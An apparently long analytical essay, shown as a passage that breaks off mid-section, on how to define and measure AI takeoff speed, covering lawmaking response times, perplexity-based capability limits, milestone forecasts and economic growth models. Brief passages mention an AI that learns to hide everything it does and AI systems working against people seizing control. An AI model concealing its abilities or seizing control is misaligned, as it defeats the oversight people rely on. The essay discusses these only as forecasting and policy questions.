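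AI can speed up lawmaking only so much if part of the process takes a fixed time. If a law needs 12 months of research and drafting and 12 months of hearings, negotiations and votes, instant research and drafting would only halve the total. To get below a year, the government would have to change the rest of the procedure or do most of the work beforehand. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. If a government can activate a prepared rule in one month, AI advancing at 10 times its earlier pace would make only as much progress in that time as it used to make in 10 months.

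The product of speed-up and response time, m × T, is more useful than either number alone, but it assumes that the speed-up is constant. If progress is accelerating, we have to replace m × T with the integral of m(t) from 0 to T. For example, if the speed-up starts at 10 and doubles every year, AI makes about 43 years of progress at the old pace in 24 months, but only about 14 in 12 months. Halving the response time then removes two thirds of the progress, instead of the half it would remove if the speed-up were constant.

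Response time has to include the time people need to notice the problem. If AI progress is ten times faster and a company conceals a dangerous ability from lawmakers for six months, that delay adds five years' worth of progress at the original pace.

The comparison should also use the speed-up of whatever the response is meant to keep up with. AI abilities might improve 10 times faster while new medicines reach patients only twice as fast, and an agency that approves medicines needs to keep up with the medicines. Even with the right speed-up, the number of years doesn't measure the danger. Twenty years of progress in translation software might be harmless, whereas Yudkowsky's AI that learns to hide everything it does could be disastrous after a few hours.

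Finally, the formula leaves out the response's effect on AI's speed. Governments or companies could slow AI down while they work on a longer-term answer. If they hold AI to twice the old pace for the 24 months, it makes 4 years of old-pace progress instead of 20.

### A limit relative to people

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or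 what would happen to a company that did not.

"Relative to people" could refer to any of the baselines above. The abilities of people without AI would grow slowly, so a limit based on them would stay almost fixed unless safety methods improved. If the baseline is people using AI, every improvement in their tools would count as growth in human ability, and the limit could rise almost as quickly as AI ability. The proposal is easier to interpret where it makes the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do, because assessing that specific ability doesn't require an overall ratio of AI ability to human ability.

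Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. Researchers then test it on text it wasn't trained on. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

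Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most techniques for building AI harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Measuring how well models predict would therefore track something common to many abilities. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of the figures that OpenAI released. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

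A perplexity of 2.1 doesn't by itself show how far an AI is above or below human ability. Someone would have to find out what models can do at each score and compare that with what people can do, which is easy for past models but hard for future ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A company could therefore agree to stop at a loss of, say, 0.7 without knowing what a model with that score could do.

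Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more doubtful about using it as a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results.

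Kaplan's figures show how much this stage can matter. According to the Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 scores 149 with roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. Mowshowitz found a similar pattern over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have similar perplexity scores, so a limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them.

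Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica notes that companies could also use the time under the limit to find better ways to train models. They might then advance unusually quickly once the limit was raised, so the limit would have delayed some progress without preventing it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. In the example of the 24-month law, a tenfold speed-up would become about fivefold,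 and AI would make about 10 old-pace years of progress instead of 20, the same saving as passing the law in half the time. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over to the leading companies, especially if a limit left them with no other way to improve their models.

Even a useful limit would be hard to apply across companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a score of 0.8 at one isn't equivalent to 0.8 at the other. Models can also divide text into pieces differently, which changes the score. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between models from the same company are still valuable and are enough to start with. They would let a company set a limit for itself, but a rival or a government would also want to know that the company had measured honestly. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies. According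 to the Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays mentions this.

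## Defining speed as the time between two milestones

The simplest way to define the speed of a takeoff is to choose two levels of AI ability and count the time between them. Choosing the levels is hard, but the method requires no growth rate or baseline period, and anybody can understand an answer such as "18 months". Like a time lead, the answer also stays the same if ability is measured on a different scale.

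### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom measures takeoff speed as the time from when AI matches an ordinary adult who has modern information sources and tools to when it reaches strong superintelligence, which outstrips humanity as a whole. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

Bostrom distinguished these speeds by what people would have time to do. During a fast takeoff, they might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to act. A moderate takeoff would let them use the laws and organisations they already had, but would leave little time to create new ones. During a slow takeoff, they could train experts, run political campaigns and try out several policies.

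The categories are too wide to separate most current forecasts. Takeoffs of two months and nine years both count as moderate, but a government that needs two years to pass a law could respond only during the nine-year one.

Bostrom's own terms for effort and difficulty are optimisation power and recalcitrance, so his formula for the speed is

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

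The effort can come from people or from AI. Suppose a system scores 100 on some index and superintelligence begins at 500.

| Research effort | Effort needed per point | Points gained per month | Time from 100 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers | 10 researcher-months | 10 | 40 months |
| 100 researchers, and AI equal to 300 more | 10 researcher-months | 40 | 10 months |
| The same researchers and AI | 40 researcher-months | 10 | 40 months |
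| AI equal to 30,000 researchers | 10 researcher-months | 3,000 | 4 days |

AI's help makes the takeoff four times as fast if the problems stay equally hard, but only keeps the speed from falling if they become four times as hard. In a real takeoff, both effort and difficulty would change, as better AI would do more research and researchers would use up the easiest ideas. We can't use the formula to determine which effect is larger, because recalcitrance is effort divided by the resulting speed. Forecasters have to estimate the difficulty from other evidence.

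### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 model measures takeoff speed as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do 100%, using data on computing power and research. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts any part of a job as cognitive if someone could do it remotely or if the brain does it. A plumber's decision about how to fix a leak is therefore a cognitive task, but turning the wrench isn't. The model weights each task by the share of pay that people earned for doing it in 2020.

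AI counts as able to do a task if companies could profitably hand the task over to it within a year, including the time to build the software and reorganise the work, whether or not they have done so. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

Davidson then estimated how much computation developers would need to train each kind of AI. His median for AI that can do every cognitive task was 10^36 calculations, using 2020 methods. His best guess for the 20% milestone was 10,000 times less, or 10^32. He thought the size of this gap was probably the most important influence on takeoff speed.

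One argument for a small gap comes from evolution. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training an AI model three times as large on three times as much data takes only about ten times as much computation. If chimpanzees could never do 20% of human work, a tenfold increase might be enough to go from below the 20% milestone to 100%. But AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it might be able to do the easiest 20% long before the hardest tasks, such as those with little training data or answers that are hard to check. Davidson's estimates for the gap ranged from tenfold to a billionfold.

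The next step is to estimate how quickly developers would cross the gap. Effective compute rises as developers spend more, chips become cheaper and training methods improve. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold each year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. If the growth rate were constant, the time in years would be log(gap) / log(yearly growth factor).

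| Gap in effective compute | Growing 5 times a year | 10 times a year | 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1 billion times | 12.9 years | 9 years | 4.5 years |

The growth rate changes in the model because AI takes over part of AI research. If researchers hand over 20% of their work to AI and spend all their time on the other 80%, they finish about 1.25 times as fast. Davidson's cautious guess was similar, with AI speeding up the research by about 1.3 times at the 20% milestone. If AI could already do 40% of the research tasks by then, he expected a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The speed-up grows as AI takes over more tasks, but the remaining human tasks limit it. In his simulations, takeoff would have lasted about 2.5 times as long without this feedback, so a three-year takeoff would have taken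 about seven and a half years.

Davidson adjusted the simulation results for factors missing from the model, such as sudden breakthroughs. He gave probabilities for two sets of tasks, assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

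His central estimate of about three years is the median for all cognitive tasks. Assuming AI improves without sudden jumps, he put the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at roughly 15%. He made these estimates in 2023, and computing power and training methods have since improved faster than the model assumed. The estimates also depended on how hard the final milestone is to reach. If his median requirement had been 10^31 calculations instead of 10^36, he would have put the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at 40%.

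Takeoff looks slower when measured on AI research tasks because AI reaches the first milestone earlier. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive work, it would already be speeding up that research considerably.

The model's takeoff also ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, when AI matches humans. Davidson thought that superintelligence would probably follow within another year.

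### Abilities and their effects

Davidson distinguished capability takeoff from impact takeoff partly because companies may not use everything AI can do. Workers earn about half of the world's yearly output of roughly $100 trillion, so AI that could do 20% of their work might be worth about $10 trillion a year, but only once companies deployed it.

He would measure impact takeoff from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output until a change comparable to the industrial revolution. If AI does what people want, he expected it to take about three years to go from the 20% to the 100% milestone in ability, but he expected companies to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for over 95%. New technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth, workers may resist, and people may not want AI making decisions even when it makes them well.

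Impact can also grow faster than ability, for instance when companies release superhuman systems after keeping their best AI for their own research. If AI systems are working against people, their impact could jump as soon as they can seize control. In AI research, Davidson expected ability and impact to rise together, since the companies know the work and face few regulatory barriers. He considered impact takeoff probably more important, but harder to forecast.

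### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group behind *AI 2027* released the AI Futures Model, which uses a later starting point. It measures the time from the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, to superintelligence. The modellers define superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

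The model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. The original version of the model estimated when this would happen by extending METR's time-horizon trend. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The model assumes that the best human researchers get about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. The second stage ends when AI matches the best researchers and can take over AI research completely. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

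Throughout a takeoff, better AI writes code faster and chooses better experiments, and the results help build the next AI. Faster coding helps less and less because the company has limited computing power for experiments. Some simulated takeoffs last months, while others stall until the company gets more computing power.

With Eli Lifland's settings, the median simulation took about five years to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate was about two years, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was about 1.5. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI would also design and manufacture better chips. The adjustment is reasonable, but it means that his two-year estimate comes largely from his judgement. Kokotajlo likewise trusted the model less for takeoff speeds than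 for the dates of milestones.

The length of the modelled takeoff also depends on when it starts. When a commenter changed only a setting for how quickly AI's time horizon grows, the takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer replied that this was probably because an Automated Coder arrived later, when computing power was growing more slowly. Kokotajlo suspects that a later start could instead mean an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated so much computing power.

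### Revisions in 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had placed the takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, within 2027. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. A later analysis raised the pace estimate to about 75%.

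The group's next two forecasts moved the arrival of the Automated Coder much earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April figures, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August ones.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
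| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, chose January 2029. By August, the forecasters also dated the milestone using AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier, partly because the doubling time shrinks in the full model.

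The August forecast moved the start of takeoff earlier but made the modelled takeoff slower. In the earlier version, software improvements took effect at once. The AI Futures Project changed the model so that a company first has to train a new AI with them, which made very short takeoffs less likely. Halstead made further adjustments by hand. He gave each simulation a one-in-four chance of a minimum takeoff length of six months, in case some research steps have to happen in sequence. He also capped many of the longest takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because AI might speed up chip production too. His adjusted takeoff ended when AI matched top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, rather than at superintelligence.

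In November, all the forecasters expected AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Lifland and colleagues say the main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by November. The forecasters also put the chance of AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

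When they kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for an AI that could replace the researchers was February 2027. This shows what the model implies if progress is already faster, but it is weak evidence for such an early date, because the same model had just failed to predict that faster progress. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

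These revisions mostly concern dates, and subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median length of takeoff. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to run from 2028 to 2038, from 2030 to 2031, or from 2036 to 2037. The median start is 2030 and the median end is 2037, which are seven years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year.

### Milestones that move

Davidson admits in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the start and end points of such measures are "pretty arbitrary". His 20% milestone depends on which year's weights he uses. He suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. With 1700 weights, they would have passed the 20% milestone long before modern AI existed. Even with 2020 weights, Davidson knows of no straightforward way to measure the share of tasks that AI could do, so nobody can tell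 exactly when it reaches 20%.

The Automated Coder sounds more concrete, but its two descriptions don't quite match. One is an AI that can replace every programmer, which would leave no programming for humans to do. The other, the test in the 2026 forecasts, is whether a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its coding AI. Suppose the AI alone produces 120 units of software, the programmers alone produce 100, and together they produce 200. The company would keep the AI, so the AI passes the test, but the company would lose 40% of its output without the programmers.

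The definition of superintelligence depends on the scale used to measure ability. For example, if the median chess professional is rated 2000 and the best human 2800, the gap is 800 Elo points, and a program that leads the best human by twice that gap is rated 4400. If strength is instead measured by the odds of winning, the two players' strengths are 1 and 100, and a program that leads by twice the gap has a strength of 298, or about 2990 Elo. A program could pass one version of the milestone years before the other. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem for research ability by measuring gaps in standard deviations, but that is also a choice of scale.

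A company can pass a milestone because of what it expects. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The company can either observe or expect this speed-up, but it must plausibly come from AI. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. If takeoff is timed from this threshold, it can begin before anybody has measured the acceleration.

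### When is AI at human level?

AI doesn't reach human level at everything at once. Suppose it matches professionals at coding in 2027, at choosing experiments in 2028 and at managing large projects in 2031, and becomes superintelligent in 2032. The time from human level to superintelligence is then five years, four years or one year, depending on which skill defines human level.

AI may also reach the milestones in an unexpected order. In the AI Futures Model, AI automates coding before it reaches human-level research taste. But in August 2026, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, while his own median forecast for an Automated Coder was more than two years away. The test covered only tasks whose answers researchers could check, so Opus 5 may not have matched experts at choosing research directions in general.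 A period measured from "human-level research taste" could therefore have already started or still be years from starting.

Progress on one ability may also reveal little about when AI will reach the next milestone. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this objection to the November forecast. METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but it doesn't help settle whether going from there to matching top experts in every field would require data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. Tadepalli considers this question the main disagreement about when superintelligence will arrive.

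### Starting the clock after acceleration has begun

Lifland and colleagues estimate that by November 2026 AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, but they did not treat the Automated Coder as having arrived in any of their forecasts. Measuring takeoff from that milestone would leave out this acceleration. If superintelligence followed the Automated Coder by six months, takeoff would be measured as taking only that long, even though AI had been speeding up its own development for longer.

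A short takeoff also doesn't mean that powerful AI will arrive sooner. When Davidson held the difficulty of the 100% milestone fixed in his model, making takeoff two years shorter delayed that milestone by about three years. A smaller gap makes the 20% milestone harder to reach, so AI begins to help with research later.

To see how much the choice of milestones matters, suppose effective compute rises tenfold in 24 months and each further tenfold rise takes half as long as the one before.

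| Effective compute | Months since the start | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 0 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks |
| 10^33 | 24 | |
| 10^34 | 36 | |
| 10^35 | 42 | Automated Coder |
| 10^36 | 45 | AI could do 100% of cognitive tasks |
| 10^37 | 46.5 | Superintelligence |

Suppose two forecasters agree on every number in this table, and both call a takeoff fast if it lasts less than a year and slow if it lasts more than three years. The one who uses Davidson's milestones gets 45 months and calls the takeoff slow, while the one who uses the AI Futures Model's milestones gets 4.5 months and calls it fast.

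The start point matters much more than the end point when progress is accelerating. If an Automated Coder needed a tenth as much effective compute, the second forecaster's takeoff would more than double, from 4.5 to 10.5 months. If superintelligence needed ten times more, the takeoff would lengthen by only about three weeks. When progress is slowing down, the end point matters more. If each tenfold rise in effective compute took twice as long as the one before, a superintelligence that needed ten times more would add more time than the whole original takeoff.

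## Defining speed by the growth of economic output

Measuring takeoff by economic output avoids having to judge when AI reaches each of two levels of ability, because statisticians already estimate output every year. Christiano calls takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. He chose output because he considers it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

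Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would require growth about six times as fast. The word "complete" means the four years must be over before the one-year doubling starts. Without that condition, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because output usually doubles over any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling.

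### Precedents in economic history

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for earlier cases of fast takeoff on any timescale. These are periods in which world output doubled in n years when it had never before doubled in 4n years or less.

Growth is fast by this test if world output doubles in some period without having first doubled in a period four times as long. This seems to have happened twice. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never previously doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000. The second case is less certain because the records are so sparse, but it coincides with the beginning of farming. The industrial revolution doesn't meet the test, so it counts as slow.

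World output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, although it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. AI Impacts doesn't count this case, because output had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen. Under the test, a 1,200-year doubling at any earlier time rules the case out, so the later fall makes no difference.

A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual, but it would have a precedent in the spread of agriculture. The evidence is no more reliable than the estimates of ancient output, which AI Impacts took from Wikipedia.

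### When AI output triples every year

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because AI might have little effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. Christiano replied with a simple model in which world output is human output plus AI output.

Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output, A, multiplies by k every year. World output is then 1 + A, and 1 + kA a year later. It doubles within the year once 1 + kA = 2(1 + A), or A = 1/(k − 2). Four years earlier, AI output was A/k⁴.

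| k | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | World output then | World output four years earlier | Growth over those four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.05 | 2.85 times | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.98 times | Fast |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.002 | 1.50 times | Fast |

The threshold between slow and fast takeoff is k = 3 − 2/k⁴, or about 2.97, where k is the factor by which AI output grows each year. People would hardly notice the difference between 2.9-fold and threefold annual growth, but only 2.9-fold growth would give a slow takeoff. If k is 2 or less, world output never doubles within a year, so there is no one-year doubling to use in the comparison.

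The bottom row illustrates the post's argument. AI output grows by the same factor every year, but four years before the one-year doubling starts, it is only 0.2% of the world economy. Its growth would barely show in world output until the last year or two.

Small changes to the model also affect the result. If human output grows by 3% a year, total output at k = 3 grows 2.2 times over the four years before the one-year doubling, so that takeoff counts as slow. The switch between slow and fast then happens at a k of about 3.2 instead.

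Adding the two outputs together also assumes that AI and people are perfect substitutes, so a unit of AI work is worth the same however much human work accompanies it. If they are more productive together, AI raises world output earlier. Suppose world output is (√H + √A)², where H is human output. At k = 4, world output then grows by a factor of 2.7 in the four years before the first one-year doubling, instead of 1.5, so the takeoff is slow. Under this formula, the takeoff is fast only if k is above about 5.6.

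Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, and raised his chance of a fast takeoff from about 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability was on takeoffs close to the boundary between fast and slow. He expected several things to slow growth, including the cost of building computers and differences in what AI and people do well. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's weakness at long tasks would by itself make AI and people complementary enough for a clearly slow takeoff. Another commenter thought they would complement each other so little that forecasters could ignore the effect.

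Christiano also conceded that the result may depend on accounting. If AI companies use most of their AI for their own research, world output depends on how statisticians value that research. He thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by others.

### Why growth speeds up in economic models

The example assumes a value for k, whereas economists try to explain what causes growth. In most of their models, output depends on capital, labour and ideas. Capital includes machines, buildings and computers, and ideas are the knowledge of how to use them. An economy can keep building machines, but each new one adds less output if the number of workers stays the same. Lasting growth in income per person therefore comes from new ideas, and the supply of researchers limits those.

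If AI and robots could do all the work, this limit would disappear, because people can build more robots much faster than they can raise more workers. Output would be B × K, where K is the amount of capital and B is how much each unit produces in a year. If society invests a share s of output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, then

growth rate = sB − δ.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that 20% of output is invested, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that capital is worth 2.5 years of output. Output per unit of capital, B, is then 0.4 and growth is 3% a year, so machines that replaced workers at today's ratio of capital to output would not speed up growth. Machines twice as productive would raise growth to 11%, and machines four times as productive would raise it to 27%.

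Growth is then exponential if B stays constant, and super-exponential but not singular if B rises at a steady rate. Growth can become hyperbolic if the machines also do the research that improves B, because more output then pays for more research, which raises B and increases output further. This can happen even in semi-endogenous growth models, in which new ideas get harder to find. Ord uses the same kind of model for AI research alone.

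An economy heading for infinite output can still have a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Suppose output is 100 divided by the number of years left until the singularity. It is then about 17 with six years left, 50 with two and 100 with one. Output triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow, even though the model breaks down one year after that doubling ends. The test depends on whether a period of rapid growth came before the first one-year doubling, and smooth hyperbolic growth of this kind provides one.

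Full automation is an extreme case. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining human tasks every year, so some tasks are always left for people. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) show why growth in this model can stay exponential. Suppose 100 workers do 100 tasks, and machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year. After about 34 years the same workers are doing 50 tasks, with two people on each. After another 34 years there are four people on each. The effect is like having a workforce that grows exponentially. Workers can keep earning about two thirds of all income even as their tasks dwindle, because those tasks are scarce and essential.

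Three economists found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. This result holds only when automation is nearly complete, so it may not describe any present-day economy.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. Their reasoning goes back to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, which is named after the rubber O-ring in the space shuttle Challenger. The failure of that one part destroyed the shuttle, however good the other parts were.

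The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of some tasks still gives a finite total. If σ is 1 or more, perfecting a single task is enough to make output infinite. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share x of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. When σ is below 1, output multiplies by

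(1 / (1 − x))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work, a third of output | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of the economy | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would make the world only 2% richer. The bottleneck also appears when productivity gains are finite. If machines do half of the economy's tasks and become 10 times as productive, output rises 1.8 times. If they become 1,000 times as productive, it rises just under 2 times, because the other half has not improved.

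This would explain why computers have changed so much without speeding up economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article by Charles Jones, who notes that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person has still grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. In one of Jones's calculations, which corresponds to a σ of 0.2, AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%.

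The results in the table depend heavily on σ, and economists don't agree on its value. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their March paper. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and notes that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The formula also assumes that displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks. If they did, output would rise further.

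Jones and Tonetti then model automation that speeds itself up. Higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, where machine productivity has grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. In the other, all machines improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, where the gap in growth rates was 9.5 points.

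If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If everything improves as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. An update, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), puts growth in the second case at 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

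The strength of the loop from output to research and back decides whether growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, Φ. When the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, output per person eventually grows Φ times as fast as total output. If the population grows at rate n, this means that

long-run growth rate of output per person = Φn / (1 − Φ), as long as Φ is below 1.

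Under the historical pattern Φ is 0.95, so with the population growing by 1% a year, growth eventually settles at 19% a year. Output then doubles every four years, but the one-year doubling that Christiano's test requires would never occur. In the computer case Φ is 2.06, so the loop produces more growth than it needs to sustain itself, and growth cannot settle at a steady rate.

These results depend on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and say how far each had been automated in different years. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and workers in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The general argument about weak links still holds, but precise dates such as 2060 deserve little confidence.

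Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a different objection, that the elasticity stops mattering much once people no longer do any of the tasks that limit growth. Jones and Tonetti expect machines to need several decades to learn jobs such as rewiring a renovated building or caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any such job that growth requires, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040.

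Part of the evidence for this is METR's time-horizon trend, but that trend covers work done on a computer, and applying it to robots is a large extrapolation. Still, the objection raises the right issue, which is how soon the last tasks are automated. This matters more than the order in which tasks are automated, because in the table above, going from 50% to 95% automation at σ = 0.5 raises output tenfold.

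### Nordhaus's tests

If an economic singularity were approaching, some statistics should change before growth explodes. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests based on this idea in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He thought the most important question was whether cheap information technology can replace other inputs or only complement them.

If information technology can replace other inputs to production, falling computer prices should raise its share of spending and of capital. Capital should also grow faster than output and take a rising share of income, since production would rely more on capital. Eventually productivity growth should accelerate. American data passed only a minority of Nordhaus's tests. He concluded that a singularity was not near, and that even the trends pointing towards one would take roughly a century to produce it.

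More recent figures are still mixed. Capital's share of income in American business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti, which is the change Nordhaus was looking for. But income from computers is still less than 5% of the economy, according to Jones's figures, because prices have fallen about as fast as use has grown. Long-run income growth remains close to 2%.

Nordhaus's tests aren't decisive, and they are better at detecting an explosion already building up in the statistics than at ruling one out. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes while capital's share of income stays around 37%, so an economist watching that share would get no warning. Their three futures for the historical pattern also look the same for 75 years, though one ends in explosive growth and another in growth of about 0.5% a year.

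### GATE and other projections

The lowest projection in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) has AI adding 0.12 percentage points to yearly growth, and the highest has the world economy growing by 30% a year or more. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), one of the most detailed models near the high end, links AI development to the whole economy in three steps.

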